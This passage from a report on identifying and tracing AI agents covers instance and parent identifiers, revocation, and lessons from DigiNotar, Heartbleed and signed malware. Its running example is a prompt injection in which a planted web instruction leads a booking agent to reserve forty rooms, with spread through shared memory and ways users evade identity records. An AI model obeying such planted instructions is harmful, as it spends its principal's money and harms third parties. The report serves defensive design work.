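| A user regenerates a reply and continues from both versions (a branch) | A separate identifier for each branch, linked to the ancestor | Paste the conversation up to the fork into a new session |
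| Software combines several instances into one (a composite) | New identifier, linked to each component | Combine them on a private computer, so that the deployer sees only separate sessions |
| A developer fine-tunes the model | New system identifier, linked to the original's | Fine-tune downloadable weights privately |
| An instance starts sub-agents | An identifier for each, linked to the instance that started it | Start them with a deployer that doesn't issue IDs |

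Linking an instance to its ancestors matters more than whether it keeps an old identifier or gets a new one. Chan and colleagues note that with these links, other definitions of an instance would work just as well, because a reader who follows the links finds the same history.

The link between two copies of an agent should record when they split. Say Ana's session reads a poisoned page at 10:05. If she split the session at 10:00, only one branch has read the page, but if she split it at 10:10, both have. A hotel that sees only "linked to the same ancestor" can't tell these cases apart. Chan and colleagues mention that future identifiers might refer to an instance during a particular period, which would help here.

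A company that fine-tunes its model every night would get 365 system identifiers a year, each with an almost empty incident record. To find a useful record, readers would have to follow the chain of identifiers back through earlier versions, but the older an incident is, the less it reveals about the current model.

Chan and colleagues point out several of these loopholes. To detect pasting, they suggest that a deployer could compare the inputs of one user's sessions for similarities, though they think such an invasive measure may only be appropriate in high-stakes settings. The comparison would also fail if the user pasted the conversation into another company's product. The links should work well for accidents and for users who have nothing to hide, but a user who wants to shed a record can do so by copying and pasting.

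Two common arrangements don't fit the definition well. Many agents now keep a long-term memory, and if several instances share one, an instance that reads a planted instruction may save it there for the others to load later. Blocking the first instance after that wouldn't protect the others. Other agents work for a team in a chat channel. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, no popular protocol supports an agent that serves several people with different permissions. If Ana starts a session and her brother joins later and asks for forty rooms, an identifier tied to Ana wouldn't show that the request came from him.

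### How companies identify agents today

Most companies are still deciding whether an agent should have its own identity, and the available figures come from surveys paid for by companies that sell related products. Otsuka and colleagues took both their figures, 21.9% for separate identities and 45.6% for shared API keys, from Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents. They say the remaining organisations use credentials inherited from humans. That would be 32.5%, but only if both figures came from one question that allowed only one answer. The figures seem more like answers to two questions, since a company could consider its agents separate and still give them a shared key.

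The most detailed figures come from *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, which sells identity software for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Asked how an agent's identity appears when it acts, 52% of respondents said as an application or workload identity, 43% as a shared or generic service account, 36% as a dedicated identity for the agent, and 31% as a human user. The percentages add up to more than 100% because many organisations use several methods.

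In Cloud Security Alliance's *Who's Behind That Action?* (2026), 32% of organisations said they could distinguish an agent's actions from a human's "very clearly". The report counts the other 68% as unable to clearly distinguish them, which makes the result sound stronger than it is. In the same survey, 69% agreed, at least somewhat, that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever initiated them.

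A later survey reported much better results. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, an API security company, and 54.5% said they require unique identities for agents and enforce the requirement. Another 32.2% had the requirement but didn't enforce it consistently, and only 3% said their agents shared or inherited credentials. Other answers from the same leaders are hard to reconcile with these. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 47% couldn't reliably list all their agents, and 46% couldn't easily produce a complete record of what a particular agent had done in the past 30 days. A company can't enforce unique identities for agents it doesn't know about. The Cloud Security Alliance's figure of 43% for shared accounts is probably closer to the truth, partly because respondents could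 report a shared account alongside better arrangements.

None of these figures shows whether two copies of the same agent get different identities. A company could truthfully report a "dedicated identity" for its booking agent while 1,000 copies of the agent all use it. The credentials in use make this likely, because an engineer can give every new copy the same key. In another Cloud Security Alliance survey, carried out with the identity company Strata, 44% of respondents said they used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and 43% said the same of usernames and passwords.

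### One bad instance in a thousand

On a busy Saturday the travel company runs 1,000 instances of its hotel agent, one for each customer. Instance 617 reads a planted instruction and starts booking blocks of forty non-refundable rooms. The hotel group notices and wants to stop it.

If all 1,000 instances share one identity, the hotel group can stop instance 617 only by blocking all of them, including the 999 that did nothing wrong. If blocking each of those 999 costs €5 an hour in lost business, the block costs €4,995 an hour and isn't worth imposing unless instance 617 is doing more damage than that. The hotel group will probably phone the travel company first and wait while an engineer looks through the logs. A shared identity does help the hotel group in one way, because a replacement for instance 617 arrives under the same name and can't escape the record.

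The same problem would arise if the travel company itself tried to cut off the instance. In Baron's survey, 49% of respondents said they would disable the identity that a misbehaving agent was using. For the 43% with agents on shared accounts, that could also cut off whatever else uses the account. Another 42% said they would shut down the computing environment where the agent runs, which can stop a single instance without stopping the others if each runs in its own container.

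If each of the 1,000 instances has its own unrelated identity, the hotel group can block instance 617 without blocking the innocent ones. But many systems restart a failed process automatically, and the replacement would arrive a few seconds later with a new identity and no record. That does no harm if the planted instruction disappeared with the old session. But if 25 instances read the page containing that instruction, they look unrelated to the hotel group, and they may have booked 1,000 rooms by the time it has blocked each of them.

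The third option is to give each instance its own identity and link it to a common parent, in this case "the travel company's hotel agent". The hotel group can block instance 617 immediately without affecting the others, and count incidents against the parent. If it suspends the parent after five bad instances in a day, the 25 instances affect about 200 rooms instead of 1,000.

A rule like this will sometimes stop the whole fleet by mistake. Suppose that on an ordinary day one instance in 1,000 goes wrong, for reasons that have nothing to do with the others. The number of bad instances per day then roughly follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1, and the chance of five or more is

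P(N ≥ 5) = 1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24) ≈ 0.0037

which is about one false alarm every nine months. The calculation assumes that failures are independent, and copies of one agent often fail together because they share a prompt and a model. When they do, suspending the parent is the right response.

| | One shared identity | 1,000 unrelated identities | Instance identities with a common parent |
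|---|---|---|---|
| Who is stopped | All 1,000 instances | Instance 617 | Instance 617 first; all 1,000 if the problem spreads |
| Who is wrongly stopped | 999 instances | Nobody | Nobody at first; the whole fleet in an occasional false alarm |
| Does a replacement escape the record? | No, but the record doesn't show which instance did what | Yes | No, as long as the parent link is genuine |

The parent could be set at several levels. If it were the model's weights, the hotel group would hold the travel company responsible for every other product built on the same model. If it were the whole travel company, suspending it would also stop the flight agent. The deployed agent is a better choice, because the travel company can fix a bad prompt or withdraw a tool at that level.

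A further level for the agent's version is often useful. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 instances received an update at noon, and the day's first three bad instances all come from those 400. If the update were unrelated, the chance of this would be 0.4³, or 6.4%. The travel company might reasonably withdraw the update and leave the other 600 instances running. A link to the system identifier, as in Chan and colleagues' scheme, would also let the model's developer collect reports from every company that uses the model, each of which may mistake a fault in the weights for an isolated incident.

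Counting incidents by parent makes big fleets look worse because they have more incidents. Ten bad instances out of 1,000 is a better record than two out of 20, but the hotel group doesn't know how many instances the travel company is running. If it asks, the travel company has a reason to exaggerate, or to start a few thousand idle instances to lower its incident rate. The hotel group would do better to divide incidents by something it can count itself, such as bookings.

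The scheme also depends on an honest party signing the parent link. The travel company's issuer can do this for its own instances, which is enough if the company wants to find its faulty agents. But a fraudulent company would register a new parent whenever the old one gets a bad reputation. Preventing this requires limiting how many parents one company can have, which is a version of the Sybil problem.

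### Agents that live for seconds

Much agent software now splits a job among helpers. The instance booking Ana's hotel might start one helper to read reviews, another to check the distance to the station and a third to compare cancellation terms, and delete each one when it reports back. Giving every helper a persistent credential would be impractical, because somebody would have to register it, protect its key and eventually retire it for a process that runs for 20 seconds. Short-lived credentials suit such helpers much better.

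This is a good argument against persistent credentials for helpers, but it doesn't apply to the parent. The travel company registers the parent once. Its issuer then gives each helper a certificate that lasts a few minutes and includes the parent's name. The software for this already exists. Otsuka and colleagues note that workload identity systems such as SPIFFE can distinguish thousands of running copies without anyone enrolling each one.

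Using short-lived helpers strengthens the case for a lasting parent, because people are slow to notice trouble. In the Cequence survey that SecureWorld describes, only 32% of organisations could automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes, and 55% needed hours and manual work. A helper that runs for 20 seconds will have stopped by then, and revoking its expired certificate would achieve nothing. The overseer can still act against the parent, or against the instance that started the helper if that instance is still running.

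The records should outlast the credentials. A helper's key can disappear after a few minutes, but its identifier has to stay in the logs, along with the name of whatever started the helper, and nobody should reuse that identifier. Keeping these entries takes little storage. If each of the 1,000 instances starts 30 helpers a day and each log entry takes 200 bytes, the total is 6 MB a day. Chan and colleagues suggest that how long to keep an ID available should depend on the field, and they compare this with the fixed periods for which banks must keep records. For a hotel booking, that might mean keeping the entries at least until the guest can no longer dispute the charge.

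Standards bodies appear to be moving towards identifying agents at more than one level. For example, China's national information technology standards committee has begun work on standards that cover identifiers for both agent packages (the software as its maker distributes it) and instances.

A drawback of a parent identity is that anyone who steals the key that signs the helpers' certificates can create as many apparently legitimate helpers as they like, which makes that key a far more valuable target than any helper's own key.

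### Robots and drones

Unlike software, a robot has a single body in a single place. But the agent controlling the robot may be running in a data centre, and it can switch to another robot or control twenty at once. Suppose the Lisbon hotel lets the agent that handled Ana's booking also direct a luggage robot, and at 15:02 the robot runs into a guest.

The investigator has to examine both the robot and the agent. The robot may have had worn brakes or a dirty sensor, so the investigator needs its maintenance history, but the agent may also have sent it down a corridor full of people. If the robot and the agent share one identity, the record of the worn brakes will follow the agent to its next robot, and the repaired robot will keep the record of an agent that no longer controls it.

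It makes more sense to give the robot and the agent separate identities and record when they were connected. The robot would have a key in a security chip and a serial number that lasts as long as the machine. The agent would have an instance identity linked to its parent. Each time the agent takes control, both would sign an entry such as "this agent controlled this robot from 14:58 to 15:20". The hotel could then take the robot out of service without interfering with the agent's other work, or bar the agent from every robot while other agents continue to use them.

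Revocation needs more care with robots than with hotel bookings. If the robot stops accepting the agent's commands halfway down a ramp, the luggage may roll into somebody. The robot needs a way to stop safely without the agent, and the emergency button on its side should work for anyone, without an identity check.

Drones are already identified as individual physical machines. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's Remote ID rule, which the agency has enforced since March 2024, most registered drones must continuously broadcast an identifier, their position and speed, and the position of the control station or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive this. The broadcast doesn't include the owner's name, but the agency can look it up in its registry and give it to the police. A neighbour can therefore report a particular drone without learning who owns it.

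Remote ID allows an identifier to move between bodies. Owners of older drones can attach a small broadcasting module, and recreational flyers may move one module between several drones if they list the module in their registration. The identifier then reliably leads to the owner but doesn't always show which aircraft was flying. That is a reasonable compromise for a hobbyist with three drones, since the main purpose is to find the responsible person, but it would work poorly for the luggage robot because the investigator also needs to know which robot's brakes to inspect.

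As a precedent for AI agents, Remote ID has two main gaps. The identifier belongs to the hardware, so the broadcast would look the same if the owner replaced the pilot with an AI agent, or one agent with another. The rule also doesn't require drones to sign their broadcasts, so a cheap transmitter can imitate a drone that isn't there. An observer can look for a drone at the broadcast position, but the hotel has no similar way to check on a cloud agent.

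Robots sold to the public show the risk of giving every machine the same key. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed flaws in several four-legged and humanoid robots from the Chinese company Unitree. The robots accepted Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth from any device that encrypted its messages with a key built into the software, which was the same in every robot. Anyone who extracted the key from one robot could connect to another nearby and use a further flaw to run commands with full control of it. An infected robot could then infect others within Bluetooth range.

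Unitree's key was meant to control access, not to identify individual robots, but sharing it across robots caused the same problem as the travel company's shared identity. A robot couldn't distinguish its owner's phone from a stranger's, and Unitree couldn't cancel the key for one compromised robot without changing it in all the others. If Unitree had given each robot its own key, someone who bought a robot and took it apart would have learned how to connect only to that one.

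## What does experience with web certificates suggest?

Websites have used certificates since the 1990s, and researchers can measure how well the system works because a public website sends its certificate to anyone who connects. Problems have included a hacked issuer, a software flaw that may have exposed the keys of tens of thousands of popular sites, and years in which browsers mostly ignored revocation. Agent identity schemes reuse much of this technology, so their designers should expect some of the same problems.

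### How a browser checks a website

When Ana opens the Lisbon hotel's website, her browser checks the site's certificate much as the hotel would check an agent's. It also confirms that the domain name in the certificate matches the address she typed.

The browser can verify a certificate even if it has no prior record of the issuer. It checks the issuer's own certificate with the key of whoever signed that one, and continues up the chain until it reaches one of the root certificates that came with the browser or operating system.

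To get an ordinary certificate, the hotel only has to show that it controls the domain, for instance by posting text supplied by the issuer on its site. A valid certificate therefore means that Ana has reached the domain in her address bar, but that domain could still belong to a swindler.

Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues (2014) used Apple's list of 222 trusted roots in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*. In *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015) found 1,946 intermediate certificates, whose holders can also sign certificates for others. Any of these issuers can vouch for any domain. The certificate format has a field for restricting an issuer to certain names, but Liu and colleagues say issuers rarely used it and few browsers supported it.

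So the hotel can't protect itself by choosing a careful issuer, because an attacker can go to a careless one. Suppose each of the 222 roots had a 0.1% chance of a serious breach in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach would be

1 − 0.999²²² ≈ 0.20

and a breach at any one of them would endanger every website.

### DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate issuer whose customers included the Dutch government. An intruder broke into its public web servers on 17 June 2011, reached its certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and produced the first rogue certificate on 10 July. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report by the security company Fox-IT, identified 531 rogue certificates and found that the intruder had compromised all eight issuing servers. The interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach* (Prins,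 2011), lists Google, Skype, Facebook, the CIA and Microsoft's update service among the names on the rogue certificates.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on 19 July. By 27 July it had revoked 332 rogue certificates and believed it had contained the problem. It didn't promptly tell its customers or the government, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised it for this in *Operation Black Tulip*. One of the certificates it had missed was valid for all of Google's subdomains. In August somebody used that certificate to intercept traffic to Google from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of people affected is uncertain, since several people can share an address and one person can use several.

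The attack was discovered when Chrome showed a warning to a user in Iran, who posted about it on a Google forum. Chrome had a built-in list of the issuers that Google used for its own sites. Most other websites had no such protection, and an attacker who chose a less prominent target might have gone unnoticed for longer.

DigiNotar missed the Google certificate because its serial number wasn't in the company's records. When a browser checked an unknown serial number, DigiNotar's status service returned "good", as was normal under the standard of the time. DigiNotar didn't change this response to "revoked" until 1 September. The company also kept its logs on servers that the intruder controlled, and investigators found evidence of tampering. Hoogstraaten and colleagues point out that a log without suspicious entries therefore proved nothing.

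DigiNotar followed good practice by keeping its signing keys in a dedicated hardware module in a physically secure room. But the intruder did not need to copy a key, because the module would sign whatever the compromised servers sent it. The security chips in Drake's proposed registry for agents would have the same limitation, because malicious software on the machine can use the chip to produce signatures.

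Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers, and the company went bankrupt. Its honest customers lost their certificates too, because nobody could reliably tell a genuine DigiNotar certificate from a rogue one.

### Certificate Transparency

After DigiNotar, engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that lets anyone see which certificates an issuer has signed. It works like this:

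1. Before issuing a certificate, the issuer sends a draft to logs run by different organisations.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry soon, usually within 24 hours.
3. The issuer includes the timestamps in the finished certificate.
4. The browser rejects a certificate that doesn't have enough timestamps from logs it recognises. Chrome has required them for new certificates since 2018.
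5. Programs called monitors read the logs and alert domain owners to certificates for their names. Anyone can run one.

The logs are append-only, meaning that operators can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without getting caught. To achieve this, a log hashes every certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats until one value, the root hash, remains. With four certificates whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the root hash is

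R = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

and the log signs R. To prove that it contains the third certificate, the log supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), and anyone can then recompute R. A log with a billion certificates needs to supply only about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. Changing an old entry would change R, and the new value would conflict with the signed ones that monitors had saved. A dishonest operator could still show one version to monitors and another to a victim, so monitors and browsers need some way to compare the root hashes they receive.

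The rogue Google certificate existed for about seven weeks before Chrome's warning became public. If browsers had required log timestamps in 2011, the certificate would have been useless in them unless the intruder logged it. Logging it would probably have alerted Google within a day or so, more than three weeks before the mass interception began. DigiNotar's own records wouldn't have mattered much either way, because the logs would have been on other organisations' computers.

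Certificate Transparency doesn't prevent an issuer from signing a bad certificate. It also does little for a small hotel that has nobody monitoring the logs, and after an alert somebody still has to get the certificate revoked. A thief who copies the hotel's existing key doesn't need a new certificate, so the logs will show nothing unusual. The logs also don't show whether an applicant is honest. A fraudster who registers a domain that looks like the hotel's can get a valid certificate for it, with all the required timestamps.

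### Heartbleed

In April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL, the software that many web servers used for encryption. A client could send a server a short test message, state its length and ask for it back, but the server didn't check the length. An attacker could send one byte, claim to have sent 65,535, and receive that byte plus whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which sometimes included the private key. OpenSSL didn't log these messages, so every affected site had to assume that somebody had its key. Each site's owner needed to fix the software, get a new certificate with a new key, and have the old certificate revoked.

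Zhang and colleagues used roughly weekly scans of the internet to see how many owners did this. Among the million most popular domains, they found 107,712 certificates whose keys Heartbleed could have exposed. Three weeks after the announcement, owners had replaced only 26.7% of them and revoked fewer than 13%. In 60% of the replacements that seemed to be a reaction to Heartbleed, nobody had revoked the old certificate, so a thief with the old key could still have impersonated the site. In 4.1% of these replacements, the owner had reused the old key, which made the replacement pointless.

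People seem to have caused most of the delay. Of the revocation lists that Zhang and colleagues downloaded, 95% were less than a day old, so issuers could add certificates often, but revocations fell every weekend. Sites that had paid for extended validation, a stricter check of the owner's identity, did only slightly better. By contrast, the web-security company Cloudflare accounted for 19,384 revocations in a single burst on 16 April. Cloudflare managed certificates for many sites and could handle them together. Agent platforms that manage their customers' keys could presumably do the same, and so act much faster than thousands of separate owners.

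Running many copies makes keys and certificates harder to replace. ScotRail switched all but one of its mobile website's servers to a new certificate in February 2014, and the last server followed in late April. That delay had nothing to do with Heartbleed and may have been harmless. But a travel company that had to replace a stolen key across 1,000 instances would need to find any instance still using it.

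### Why browsers skipped the check

Revoking a certificate only works if somebody checks for the revocation. Liu and colleagues tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system in 2015 and found that none of the mobile browsers checked. On desktops, every browser except Internet Explorer accepted a website's certificate when it couldn't find out whether the issuer had revoked it. Chrome also used a list of revocations that Google selected, but the list covered only 0.35% of all revocations.

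Browser makers had reasons not to check strictly for revoked certificates. A browser could download the issuer's full list of revoked certificates, but for the median certificate the list was 51 KB, and some lists reached 76 MB. It could instead query the issuer about one certificate through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), but this delayed the connection and revealed to the issuer which website the user was visiting. If the issuer's server was down, a strict browser would refuse to open a page that a competitor's browser opened normally. Most browsers therefore "soft-failed", meaning that they accepted the certificate if they received no answer.

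Soft-failing makes the check nearly useless against a capable attacker. To exploit a stolen website key, a thief usually has to get between the user and the website, for instance on the same Wi-Fi network, and from there can also block the browser's request to the issuer. Liu and colleagues describe a standoff in which website owners saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and the resulting lack of revocations gave browser makers little reason to check.

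A hotel checking an agent's certificate is better placed than a browser to insist on an answer from the issuer. A thief with a stolen agent key contacts the hotel from outside and normally can't interfere with the hotel's own connection to the issuer. The hotel can also wait a fraction of a second before accepting a €600 booking, and it may lose money if the booking is fraudulent. It could reasonably refuse expensive requests whenever the issuer doesn't answer. But hotels would need the check more often than browsers do, because a thief can use a stolen agent key from anywhere, without intercepting anybody's traffic.

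### Shorter lifetimes

Issuers and browser makers have since turned to expiry, which every browser already enforces. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, switched off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason and says Let's Encrypt will continue to publish revocation lists. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week. Website owners must request them, and Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt rolls out 6-day and IP-based certificates* reports that there is no plan to make them the default.

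Certificate lifetimes are falling for everyone else too. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, in which issuers and browser makers agree on rules for certificates, voted to cut the maximum lifetime from 398 days to 47. Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and 25 issuers voted in favour, five issuers abstained, and nobody voted against. The intermediate steps in the table come from a schedule published by the issuer DigiCert. The last column assumes that somebody copies the key at a random moment in the certificate's life and nobody revokes the certificate.

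| Certificate | Maximum lifetime | Average time the stolen key remains useful |
|---|---|---|
| Issued before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 199 days |
| Issued from 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| Issued from 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| Issued from 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |
| Let's Encrypt's short-lived option | 160 hours | 80 hours |
| One-hour certificate for an agent | 1 hour | 30 minutes |

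The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that a certificate records what was true on the day of issue and becomes less reliable with age. If a hotel sells its domain, its old certificate may stay valid after the sale. The ballot also describes revocation services as too slow, unreliable and intrusive to protect users on their own, whereas expiry works without further action by the owner or the issuer.

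If the sites affected by Heartbleed had used one-hour certificates with a new key each time, owners who only fixed the software would have been safe from copied keys an hour later, and so would owners who forgot to revoke their old certificates.

Keys can be replaced more often in agent systems than is done on the web, because SPIFFE already lets companies replace a running program's key every hour without changing the program's name.

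But short lifetimes only help against a thief who copies a key and leaves. A thief who still controls the machine will get each new key as it arrives. Short lifetimes also make everyone depend on the issuer being available. A website that renews its 47-day certificate two weeks early can survive a week-long outage at its issuer. An agent that renews its one-hour certificate after 30 minutes stops working if an outage lasts much longer than half an hour. A company may respond by giving its agents a long-lived backup key, and thieves would look for that key instead.

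### Signed malware

Code signing is a closer parallel to agent identity than website certificates are, because people rely on the signature when they let a program act on their computer. A software publisher gets a certificate from an issuer and signs its programs with the matching key. Windows shows the publisher's name when a signed program requests extra privileges, and some antivirus products treat signed files as less risky.

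Criminals can also obtain valid signatures. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017), in *Certified Malware*, studied malicious Windows files and identified 72 certificates whose keys or signing machines had probably been compromised. Eight publishers confirmed the abuse, and five of them had not known about it. Criminals had obtained another 27 certificates by impersonating real companies.

One of the cases Kim and colleagues studied resembles prompt injection. A family of malware infected developers' computers and inserted itself into the programs they were building, which the developers then signed and distributed. The study found that variants of this malware could reach 93,016 other machines from 180 developer machines. Nobody had to steal a key, and every signature correctly identified the publisher. An agent that reads a malicious page and then signs a booking is in a similar position to those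 developers.

The problem has continued since then. In *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 3.2 million malicious files with signatures. Many of these signatures were crude fakes that Windows would flag. But 11,797 certificates from publicly trusted issuers had signed malware, and the issuers had revoked only 17.56% of them. About 40% of the malware files signed with such certificates still passed Windows' signature check when the study was written.

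These figures show that a valid signature is a poor reason to skip other checks, especially when attackers know that a signature will get them past those checks. They don't show how likely a signed program is to be malicious, because both studies began with files already known to be bad. Most signed software may well be harmless.

Zhao and colleagues also found that abusers often returned after losing a certificate. In one case, the issuer Sectigo revoked two certificates, and the attacker then obtained 16 more from Sectigo under fake identities. Other abusers made tiny changes to a company's name, such as replacing the capital "I" in "SOLUTIONS" with a lowercase "l". Shorter certificate lifetimes wouldn't discourage such people much. Of the certificates that abusers obtained directly from issuers under stolen or invented identities, 84% were one-year certificates, compared with 29% of those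 on harmless software. One-year certificates were the cheapest, and the abusers probably expected to lose them soon anyway.

### When old signatures still matter

Expiry offers little protection against signed malware, because people run programs for years after the publisher signed them. Windows will accept a program after its certificate has expired if a timestamping service confirms that the publisher signed it before then. Kim and colleagues estimated that 80% of abusive certificates remained a threat for more than 5.6 years after they first signed malware.

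Revoking an old certificate may even be impossible. Issuers sign their revocation lists, and some destroy the signing key once their own certificate has expired, as their rules require. Zhao and colleagues found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked abusive certificates were in this or a similar situation, and they call these "ghost certificates".

Signed records of what agents did will have the same problem. Suppose the hotel instance signs a booking in December with a key that expires within the hour, and Ana disputes the booking in March. To prove that the certificate was valid at signing, the hotel has to keep a copy of it and get a timestamp from someone Ana also trusts. If the travel company later discovers that a thief had the key from 10:00, it has to invalidate the signatures made after 10:00 but preserve the earlier ones. Issuers of code-signing certificates often got this wrong. Of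 the 1,354 revoked certificates that Zhao and colleagues checked, 322 had a revocation date later than the first known abuse, which left the signatures on some malware valid.

Agent systems therefore need different rules for access and for evidence. A hotel deciding whether to accept a request only needs to know whether the agent's credential is valid now, and a one-hour certificate works well for that. An investigator needs to check old signatures long after the signing keys are gone, so somebody has to keep the public keys, timestamps and revocation records.

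### Where agents differ from websites

Removing DigiNotar worked because a few browser makers control which certificate issuers most browsers accept. Agents have no equivalent yet, so each hotel and bank would keep its own list of issuers, and some would be slow to update it. Payment networks or security companies such as Cloudflare could maintain a shared list, though this would let them shut out competitors' agents. A large issuer would also be harder to remove than DigiNotar, which was small enough to drop within days. If one issuer vouched for half of all shopping agents, many services would hesitate to drop it even after an equally serious breach.

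Agent systems can avoid one of the web's mistakes by limiting what each issuer can vouch for. In SPIFFE, an organisation's issuer covers only that organisation's names. If the hotel trusts the travel company's issuer only for names that begin with "travel.example", an intruder there can create false agents for the travel company but not for Ana's bank. Requiring this limit from the start would be much easier than adding it later, which browser makers found hard because the web already had hundreds of issuers and millions of certificates.

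Public logs would also be useful for agents, but not for every certificate. A website with 47-day certificates needs about eight a year. If each of the travel company's 1,000 instances gets a new certificate every hour and starts 30 short-lived helpers a day, each with its own certificate, the company needs 54,000 certificates a day. Publishing them all would reveal how much business it does, and hardly anyone would read the entries. The logs could instead list parent identities and the keys that may sign for their instances. The travel company would then discover if another issuer had registered a false "travel.example" agent, much as Google could have discovered DigiNotar's certificate.

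For the remaining certificates, the travel company could keep a private log and publish only its signed root hash, say once an hour. The hash wouldn't reveal any customer's booking. But if the company later edited the log to hide which instance had booked forty rooms, an investigator with the published hashes could detect the change. This would help avoid the situation at DigiNotar, where investigators couldn't trust the logs. It wouldn't help if the company had never logged the booking.

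The comparison is weakest when an agent goes wrong although nothing is wrong with its key. Thousands of servers may share a large website's certificate, but they do roughly what their owner programmed them to do, and changing that usually takes an update or a break-in. A thousand copies of an agent each read different web pages and messages, any of which might contain a planted instruction. A copy that follows one still has a genuine, correctly logged certificate, and even an hour is enough time to book hundreds of rooms. The hotel or the travel company would still need spending limits to prevent that.

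## Does a persistent identity make harmful actions easier to trace?

To trace the forty hotel rooms back to a person, an investigator has to connect four records:

1. The hotel's log shows the time of each booking and the identifier that came with it.
2. The agent's identifier, if it has a valid certificate, leads to the deployer, in this case the travel company.
3. The travel company's log shows which instance was using the identifier at that time, and for which customer's account.
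4. The account leads to the principal, Ana.

A persistent identity mainly helps with step 2. Suppose the hotel can currently identify the deployer in half of all cases, and each of the other three steps works 90% of the time, independently. The investigator then reaches the principal in 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 36%, of cases. If signed identifiers raise the 50% to 99%, the total roughly doubles to 72%. More than a quarter of investigations would still fail, for instance because the hotel didn't store the identifier or the travel company's log had a gap.

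The account may also be under an invented name. Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that some online services can attribute an action only to a pseudonymous user. Binding each agent to a legal person would fix this, though it raises privacy questions.

### Scam calls

In their 2024 proposal, Chan and colleagues imagine a user who tells an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several sub-agents, perhaps with different deployers, and they all call victims through one telephone company. Each sub-agent presents an ID that names its deployer and links to the agent that created it. The telephone company stores the ID with its record of the call. When victims complain, the police look up the calls, get a warrant for the deployers' logs if they need one, and follow the links to the original agent and its user.

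Without IDs, the telephone company has an account name, which the scammer may have invented, and perhaps a network address. The address probably belongs to a data centre that thousands of customers share, so the police have to ask the internet provider which company was using it, then ask that company which customer was responsible. If the scammer ran twenty sub-agents with four deployers, the police might open twenty separate cases, but a link to a common ancestor would show them that all twenty sub-agents belong to the same case.

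Chan and colleagues say IDs might only save time in this case, since the police could perhaps have found the scammer through network addresses anyway. But saving time can decide whether an investigation succeeds. If an internet provider deletes its address records after six months and the police need eight months to work through four deployers, saving three months lets them find the scammer before the records are gone. The sub-agents may also keep calling people during the investigation.

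The scammer could still run the agents without IDs, but Chan and colleagues reply that the telephone company could refuse to connect such agents. This would probably stop careless scammers, but a determined one would look for somebody else's ID to use. A scammer can also easily avoid the links by opening a separate account with each deployer and starting every sub-agent by hand, which leaves no common ancestor to record.

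### The key, the instance and the cause

People often talk about tracing an action as if it had one answer, but an investigator can establish at least three different things.

| Question | Evidence | Why the answer might be wrong or incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Which key signed the request? | The signature and the certificate | A thief may have copied the key |
| Which instance acted? | The deployer's record of which process was using the key | Several instances may share the key, or the record may have gaps |
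| What caused the action? | What the instance read, what its user asked for, and how its owner had set it up | Several causes may have combined, or nobody kept the transcript |

Chan and colleagues describe another case, in which an agent recommends films and products to its user and presents its ID to every service it visits. The agent malfunctions and starts spamming discussion forums. Several forums report the same ID to the deployer, which investigates and may shut the agent down. The ID lets the deployer trace reports from different services to the right agent. But Chan and colleagues say the malfunction could have happened by chance or through prompt injection, and the forums would see the same valid ID in both cases, so the ID wouldn't show which one was the cause.

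The deployer needs to know whether somebody planted an instruction. If so, other instances may have read it too, and the police may want to find whoever wrote it.

When the rival hotel plants an instruction to book forty of its rooms, the investigator can correctly establish that the travel company's key signed the requests and that instance 617 sent them while working for Ana, but the company, the instance and Ana are all victims. The rival signed nothing, so no identity scheme for agents would put its name in the logs. To find the rival, the investigator has to recover the text that the instance read and find out who controlled the page it came from.

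A good test would be to restart the instance from a saved state twenty times, with the planted line removed, and see what it books. If it books one room in all twenty runs, the planted line was very likely the cause. If it still books forty rooms in three runs, the agent also has a fault of its own. A persistent identifier helps by leading the investigator to the right transcript, but someone still has to work out what went wrong.

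### Experiments on finding the fault

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tests how well AI models can identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents worked together on questions that required, for example, searching the web.

They define the cause by asking what would have happened otherwise. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run, replace agent i's action at step t with a correct one, and assume that the later steps follow correctly. The original action was a decisive error if

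Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0

and if a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

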